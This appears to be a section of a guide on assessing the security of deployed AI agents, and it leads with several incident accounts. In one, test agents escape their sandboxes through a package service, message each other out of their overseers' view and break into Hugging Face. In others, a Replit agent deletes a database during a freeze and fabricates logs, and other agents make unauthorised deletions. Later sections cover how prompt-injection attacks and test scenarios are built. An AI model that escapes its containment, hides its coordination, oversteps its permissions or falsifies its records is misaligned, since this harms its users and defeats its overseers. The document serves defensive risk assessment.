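The difficulty of the tasks contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. Many agents carried on after finding the correct answer because they had read online that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not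 check this, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores.

Several safeguards failed, starting with isolation. The sandboxes blocked direct access to the internet, but the package service needed internet access to work, and the agents used its connection to get out of the sandboxes. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for the service, which let agents working on separate tasks leave messages for each other.

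OpenAI monitored its agents better than it responded to what it found. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

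OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents have, including cyber classifiers and automatic review of actions, to measure what the models could do. It says its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement about its own product after the event.

A buyer would have found little warning in a system card. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no card. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part: agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Sol's prompt injection scores were irrelevant because nobody had attacked the agents. METR's finding that Sol cheated more often than other public models was much closer to what happened. OpenAI also tested whether Sol stays within its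 scope in hacking tasks, and without safeguards it failed in almost half of cases. OpenAI published that result in September, alongside GPT-6 Astra.

### Agents under test and agents at work

The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into another company. The agents were being tested with reduced safeguards on a task that called for hacking, and many were given a problem that no model had solved. Those that drove the incident also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. The incidents Anthropic has disclosed from misconfigured evaluations, and the unsanctioned actions in AISI's cybersecurity exercise, also involved agents under test. News reports about "rogue" agents can obscure whether the agents were being tested or used by customers.

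The failure of isolation is more relevant to customers, because many deployed agents have a similar opening in the connection they need to do their work. The mail assistant, for example, needs to reach the mail server. If the company assumes that the assistant is isolated because it can reach nothing else, it makes the same mistake OpenAI made with the package service.

Failures of agents in ordinary use tend to be simpler. Ng and colleagues include two in their survey of incidents. In one, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. It then created 4,000 fake users and false logs. The permissions layer failed, since the agent could delete a live database when it had no authority to do so.

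In the Replit incident, a model that respected the freeze would not have deleted the database, and one that reported honestly would have made the loss easier to discover. Both faults are partly the model's, even if a rule in the harness could have prevented the damage. This makes it hard to accept Ng and colleagues' argument that in cases like this the model's training was irrelevant or made things worse.

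System cards contain evidence about this kind of failure, though not about Replit's agent. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes a session from its behavioural audit in which the model received a reminder to get explicit confirmation before deleting anything. The model treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5, although it took reckless actions less often. A buyer who had read this would know not to rely on a written instruction to protect a database. The buyer couldn't use the audit scores to estimate how often such a deletion would happen, because Anthropic chose many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

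The other case shows how people can disagree about which layer failed. According to press reports cited by Ng and colleagues, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro try to delete and recreate the environment of a cost-tracking service. A 13-hour disruption followed. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Both accounts could be true, since an agent may choose a destructive step that a badly set permission then allows. A system card for the model would not have helped, because the model's developer could not have known which environments Amazon's engineers would let the agent delete.

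### What case reports can prove

A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. EchoLeak, for example, showed that a planted email could leak data from an assistant with several filters. Case reports also show how faults combine, which a test of one component would miss. In Novee's work, each step in the harness looked safe until somebody followed its output to the next step.

They don't give a rate. To calculate one, a reader would need the number of uses and the share of failures that become public:

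rate = reported failures ÷ (uses × share reported)

For most products, outsiders can't calculate an incident rate from customer reports, because they don't know how many sessions carried the risk or what share of incidents were reported. Suppose ten customers report in a year that an agent deleted a database. If agents had the access to do this in 100,000 sessions and every affected customer reported it, the rate is one in 10,000 sessions. If there were 100 million such sessions, it is one in 10 million. If only one in ten affected customers reported it, either rate is ten times higher. AISI could report that ten of 122 runs were affected because it set up and counted the runs itself, which nobody does for all the customers of a commercial agent.

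Whether a failure becomes public depends first on whether anyone notices it. EchoLeak would have looked to the victim like a broken image, and Meged's last method left nothing in the logs. When a vendor says it knows of no exploitation, a buyer needs to know whether the vendor's records could have revealed any.

After that, what the public learns depends on what companies choose to disclose. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. OpenAI later published far more than the law usually requires companies to disclose, and it asked METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research for an outside review. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their 91-page review to events from 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June and of the week that passed before OpenAI noticed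 the break-in.

Counting vulnerability reports is a bad way to compare vendors, because a vendor that pays people to look for faults will have a longer public record of them than one that doesn't. Anthropic, for example, paid Novee for several rounds of findings in Claude Code, and each round added to the product's record. In the AI Agent Index, 12 of the 30 agents had no published bug bounty or other way to report a vulnerability, so a researcher who finds a fault in one of them may have nowhere to send it.

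## How a buyer can assess an agent in its own setting

No system card, product test or incident report gives the failure rate of one particular company's agent, so the company has to work out an estimate itself. It can do so in eight steps:

1. List what the agent reads, what it can reach and what it can change.
2. Find the published result for the most similar surface.
3. Check that result's model version, attacker, number of attempts and safeguards.
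4. Mark everything that no published test covers.
5. Test the agent as configured.
6. Set limits on what it can do.
7. Monitor it in use.
8. Retest after a change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

A company can take these steps out of order. If it finds unnecessary access in the first step, for example, it should remove that access at once. Otherwise it will test a configuration it doesn't want.

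### What the mail assistant reads, reaches and changes

The mail assistant reads incoming email and attachments, files on the shared drive and, if it has a memory, its own notes from earlier tasks. Strangers can put text in the mailbox directly. They can also get text onto the drive, because when an employee saves a supplier's invoice there, any text hidden in it is saved too.

The assistant can reach the sales mailbox, the whole drive and, through the mail server, any email address. Its tools can only read mail, search files and send messages, so it seems able to change very little. The company should also list the service account's rights, because a software update may add a tool that uses them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an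 example of overly broad permissions.

The list should also include backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

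Other companies' tools are easy to overlook. In a scenario from the joint guidance, a purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and its owner checks its permissions only when deploying it. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. For each tool, the list should include who maintains it and when its permissions were last checked.

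### Finding the closest published result

VentureBeat advises buyers to label each agent by surface and to treat it as untested if the developer has published nothing for that surface. Suppose the mail assistant runs on Claude Opus 5. It works through mail and file tools, so the closest result is the one from the Gray Swan benchmark, which includes tool use. The browser test is a worse match for the surface, but its attacks came from professional red-teamers. The two results differ from the assistant's situation in several ways:

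| | Gray Swan benchmark | Browser test | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Whichever version the vendor runs |
| Surface | Coding, computer use and other tools | Web browser | Mailbox and shared drive |
| Attacker | A fixed list of attacks that had worked on several models | Professional red-teamers | Anyone who can email the company |
| Attempts | One | Ten per environment, each counted separately | As many as attackers care to send |
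| Safeguards | None | None | Mail filters and an employee's approval |
| Attack success rate | 0.2% | 3.70% | Unknown |

No published test covers the company's filters, its employees' attention, the service account's rights or the notes in the assistant's memory. The company should write "untested" beside each of these, because somebody may later read a blank entry as "no problem found".

Safeguard figures need particular care because a developer's best figure is often for its own product. VentureBeat recommends that buyers ask for written confirmation of which figure applies to their integration.

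### An estimate for one year

Suppose that 60 emails with planted instructions reach the assistant in a year. No system card could supply this number, because it depends on who wants to attack the company. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. The earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance of at least one success.

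At the benchmark's 0.2 percent, the company should expect 0.12 successes a year and has an 11 percent chance of at least one. At the browser test's 3.7 percent, it should expect 2.2 successes and has a chance of about 90 percent. The number of attempts matters as much as the rate:

| Attempts a year (assumed) | Expected successes at 0.2% | Chance of at least one at 0.2% | Expected successes at 3.7% | Chance of at least one at 3.7% |
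|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.012 | 1% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 60 | 0.12 | 11% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 600 | 1.2 | 70% | 22 | Over 99.9% |

The two rates come from different tests, so the true rate may not fall between them. It could be below 0.2 percent if attackers send the assistant only crude attacks, or above 3.7 percent if the assistant has a weakness that neither test covered.

The chance of at least one successful attack also depends on how similar the attacks are. Suppose one attacker sends the same invoice 60 times, and the assistant either falls for it every time or never does. If the chance that it falls for this invoice is 3.7 percent, the expected number of successes is still 2.2, but the chance of at least one is only 3.7 percent. Real attacks will probably be somewhere between identical and independent.

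After a few months, the company can replace the assumed 60 with a number from its own logs. If the mail filter flags 15 emails in three months and an employee finds that five are harmless, the filter has caught ten real attacks. If tests show that it catches half of such attacks, the true number is about 20, or 80 a year. Surveys can't supply this figure. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 65 percent of enterprises reported an agent-related incident, according to IT Brew, but that percentage doesn't show how many attacks each company faced.

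Both rates describe a model without safeguards, so the company's controls should reduce the number of successes. Requiring an employee's approval may not reduce it much. In Anthropic's study, people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If employees stopped the same share of harmful messages, the expected number of successes would fall from 2.2 to 1.9.

Even a rough estimate can help with a decision. If each successful attack costs the company 20,000 euros, the expected loss is 2,400 euros a year at the lower rate and 44,400 at the higher one. A safeguard that costs 10,000 euros a year and stops most attacks would be worth buying only at the higher rate. The buyer can't tell from the published figures which rate applies, which is a good reason to pay for a test.

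### How many scenarios to test

The company should test a copy of the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, tools, account rights and filters as the real one. The copy works on a drive of invented contracts, and its mail server captures outgoing messages without delivering them. If every contract contains a unique code, testers can search the captured messages for those codes instead of relying on the assistant's account of what it did.

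If the company runs 299 independent scenarios and no attack succeeds, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that the attack success rate is below 1 percent, by the formula used earlier for perfect scores. With 59 scenarios, it could claim only a rate below 5 percent, and with 29, below 10 percent. If one attack succeeds, the company needs 473 scenarios in total to claim a rate below 1 percent.

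A buyer has to choose the number of test scenarios in advance, because it can't claim 95 percent confidence if it keeps adding scenarios until the result looks good. If it repairs a weakness after a failed test, it needs new scenarios, since the repair may work only against the old ones.

Repeated attempts don't count as new scenarios, so a company that runs 30 scenarios ten times each has tested 30 scenarios, not 300.

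Even an attack success rate below 1 percent can leave a substantial risk. With 60 attempts a year, a true rate of 1 percent would mean a 45 percent chance of at least one success. To show by testing alone that this chance is below 5 percent, the company would need about 3,500 scenarios without a successful attack. Few companies could run that many, so most will also have to limit the damage that a successful attack can do.

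### What to put in the scenarios

A useful test set varies the location of the planted text, the attacker's goal and the assistant's task. The text could be in the body of an email, an attachment, a quoted earlier message, the sender's signature or a file on the drive. The attacker might want the assistant to send contracts, reveal the price list, promise a discount, put false bank details in a reply, hide a complaint or save an instruction in its memory. With ten ordinary tasks, these five places and six goals give 300 combinations.

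The combinations won't be fully independent. An assistant that ignores everything in signatures will pass all 60 signature scenarios for the same reason. The company can reduce this problem by having several people write the attacks, including someone from outside the company, but it should still treat the 1 percent limit as optimistic.

The buyer should also withhold some test scenarios from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to pass them. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar precaution by evaluating models on sequestered data in a testbed launched in July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

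A fixed set of attacks can't show what a persistent attacker would achieve. The company could give a skilled tester a few days to attack the copy, study its replies and try again. It should count these results separately, because a success reveals a weakness to fix but is little evidence of how often ordinary attacks would work.

Some scenarios should have no attacker. Testers might leave an order out of the drive to see whether the assistant says it can't find the order or invents a delivery date. A file might contain a colleague's password, which the assistant has no permission to use. A manager might ask it to clear the backlog by Friday. For each scenario, the testers should write down beforehand what counts as a failure.

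The set also needs harmless tasks, because an assistant that refuses to read anything would pass every attack scenario. The most useful ones look a little suspicious. For example, a genuine customer may write "please forward this to your accounts department", which is a normal request even though it is an instruction from outside. Suppose the assistant handles 276 of 300 harmless emails correctly without the filters and 261 with them. The filters then stop it from correctly handling another 5 percent of harmless emails. At 500 emails a day, employees would have to deal with about 25 more themselves.

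VentureBeat advises companies to set a pass threshold and keep agents out of service if they miss it. The threshold should cover both attacks and harmless inputs, for example no successful attacks in 299 scenarios and at least 85 percent of harmless emails handled correctly. Red Hat recommends recording red-team results and scores for the exposure of personal data before deployment. The company can also compare the next test's results with this record.

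### Limits, monitoring and retesting

The simplest way to limit the harm the mail assistant could do is to give it access to less. NIST notes that companies can already use narrow credentials that work only for a particular service. The assistant could have one that opens only the order folder on the drive. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter approach, still a research question, in which an agent receives each permission only for the task that needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. That would be less convenient for recurring tasks such as answering order enquiries.

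ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In a passage quoted by the website TinyFish, they add that until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. By that standard, the assistant shouldn't have access to the contracts at all. The agencies also suggest considering simpler alternatives. For example, an order-tracking page could answer the customers' most common question without an agent.

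Nobody can take back an email once it has arrived, so the mail server could hold messages with attachments for an hour before sending them. Firm rules like this take little work to test because they don't depend on the model's judgement. To check a rule that blocks attachments to unapproved addresses, for example, the company needs only a few test messages for each way of sending an attachment.

The company should store the logs where the assistant can't alter them. The mail server could raise an alert when the assistant contacts a new address or opens files about a customer who hasn't written. Once a week, an employee could read a sample of conversations that raised no alert.

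An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after receiving a warning, and about two weeks later its agents entered Hugging Face. A buyer should therefore name a person who can switch the assistant off, and occasionally send the assistant a harmless test attack to see whether the alert arrives and how long that person takes to respond.

A new model version, system prompt, tool, filter or data source can invalidate the old results. After a small change, such as a new sentence in the system prompt, the company can start by rerunning a few dozen old scenarios to check for obvious failures. If it switches to a new model or adds a tool that sends data outside, it needs a full test with fresh scenarios before it can again claim a rate below 1 percent. In the case of a new tool, this is because none of the old scenarios would have used it.

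### Questions for the vendor

The company depends on its vendor for much of this information. Six requests cover the main points:

| Request | Document that could answer it | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates for mail and file tools, per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards | The model's system card and a test report on the product | One score for "security" without a surface or an attacker |
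| The safeguards included in this configuration, and who can switch them off | A written list attached to the contract | A link to the model developer's figures for its own app |
| Past incidents and vulnerabilities | Security advisories, CVE records and a history of fixes | "No known exploitation", from a vendor that keeps no logs that would show any |
| What the logs contain, how long the vendor keeps them and whether customers can export them | A sample log and the retention policy | A promise that logs are available on request |
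| Tests and audits by outsiders | The full report, with its method and who paid for it | A certificate for information security alone |
| Notice before a change to the model, prompts, tools or filters | A contract clause with a notice period, and a version history | "We continuously improve our product" |

VentureBeat suggests that buyers make two of these points conditions of the tender, namely that the vendor has tested the model against an attacker that adapts to it and that someone outside the company has tried to break the model.

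A vendor may refuse to publish a test report but share it under a confidentiality agreement. For the buyer, this is nearly as good as a published report, as long as the report names the tested version. A vendor with no report to share may still sell a decent product, but the buyer should then budget for its own test or use the assistant only for work where a failure would do little harm.

The contract should set a separate deadline for reporting incidents. Otherwise the company may learn of an attack on its assistant only after the logs needed to investigate it have expired.

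### Documents for a deployed agent

Researchers have proposed several formats that would make these answers easier to compare. They cover different things, so a company could use more than one:

| Format | What it records | Example for the mail assistant | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for a whole product | Components, data flows, intended use, test results | "Searches the shared drive through a service account" | Some companies publish them, including Red Hat for its chatbot |
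| Hazard-Aware System Card | The same, plus known hazards, guardrails and fixes for each version | "Version 1.3: fixed a leak through quoted messages" | Proposal |
| Policy Card | Rules for one deployment and the evidence that each rule requires | "Deny attachments to addresses outside the customer database" | Proposal |
| Safety case | A claim that a system is safe enough, with argument and evidence | "The assistant cannot send contracts to strangers, because ..." | Google DeepMind has published one for a model |

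Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate their Hazard-Aware System Card with every release. A company could then automatically refuse an update whose card lists a hazard with no record of whether anyone has dealt with it, and its purchasing department could fill in security questionnaires from the same file. Their numbering system for hazards would work best if a central body assigned the numbers. Until one exists, they would let each company assign its own, although they accept that this could cause overlaps and confusion.

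Mavračić's Policy Cards break each rule into a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, such as denying the action. Exceptions need a named approver and an expiry date, so that a temporary permission doesn't become permanent. Mavračić supplies examples from finance, healthcare and defence, and a program that checks a card for errors. The program can confirm that a card is complete and consistent, but not that its rules are sensible.

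A safety case requires the most thought, because someone has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For the mail assistant, the argument could fit on a page: the assistant can't open the contracts folder, a test confirmed this on a given date, and an alert is sent if the account's rights change. The owner should start by defining the system precisely, since outside reviewers couldn't tell which system Google DeepMind's case covered.

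For most buyers, a component list, a page of rules and a dated test report would provide most of the benefit, whatever the format.

### Security standards for agents

The Frontier Model Forum considers two well-established general standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, still relevant to the infrastructure under an agent. But it points out that NIST did not design its framework for the capabilities of current agents. Two standards for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, describe the management processes a company should have. None of the four includes a test of an agent's resistance to planted instructions.

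Specific standards for agents are still incomplete. NIST plans a set of "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses. (US agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching for these documents.) The only outline released so far, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI. In it, the volume on agents comes last in the planned order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027.

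NIST has moved faster on identity. In October 2026, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people it works for, minimal access that its owner can revoke, and a log that it cannot alter. The mail assistant would therefore need its own account rather than one shared with the sales staff. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come.

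NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including validating the monitoring itself. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, and that a prompt injection counts as an instruction, so actions caused by one fall outside the definition. The mail assistant's incident plan has to cover both uninstructed actions and prompt injections, because either could lead to stolen contracts, the main worry. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains more broadly that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed.

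A buyer can already use the joint guidance from the six cyber agencies as a checklist. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, published another useful checklist in December 2025, covering the top ten risks for agents. Neither provides certification, and there is still no agreed standard for measuring resistance to prompt injection. A vendor that claims to "comply with NIST" on agent security should be able to name the document it means.

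### Who is responsible, and what small buyers can do

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among several groups. Developers are responsible for the model. They should anticipate how customers will use it, assess the general risks, help with safeguards further down the chain and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers handle isolation, access rights and monitoring, and check the agent's inputs and outputs. Users decide what the agent is for and how much to trust it with. Third parties, such as online shops that agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.

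The fifth group, the providers of tools and harnesses, is defined but has no list of duties. This matters for the mail assistant because an outside vendor supplies the program that runs its tools and applies its permissions. The company, which is both deployer and user, can't inspect or repair that program, so it should put the vendor's duties in the contract.

The Forum's members are large AI developers, who benefit if others take on much of the work. Still, the work is mostly divided according to who can change what. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude, and only the company using it can narrow the rights of its service account. But developers and vendors choose the default settings, and many customers never change them, so whoever chose a bad default is partly responsible for it.

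A small company may not be able to do all this. Writing and checking 299 scenarios takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each, and a firm with 15 employees is unlikely to have anyone who knows how to attack an agent. Chris Harris of the security company DTEX told IT Brew that the US government can share information about good practice but lacks the resources to help the private sector at the necessary scale.

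The objection is strongest against the large test. The list of access rights, the written questions and a few firm rules take perhaps a day or two, and they protect the company even if its model is easy to fool. A test with 29 scenarios can't show that an assistant's failure rate is as low as 1 percent, but it would probably catch one that fails one time in five, which would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing all 29.

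Small buyers could also share the cost of testing. Many of them use the same product in similar ways, so a vendor could test two or three typical configurations and give every customer the results, or a trade association could commission the test. Each customer would then only need to check what differs in its own set-up, such as the folders it has connected. Until vendors offer this, a company that can't test its assistant should not give it access to contracts and other sensitive files.
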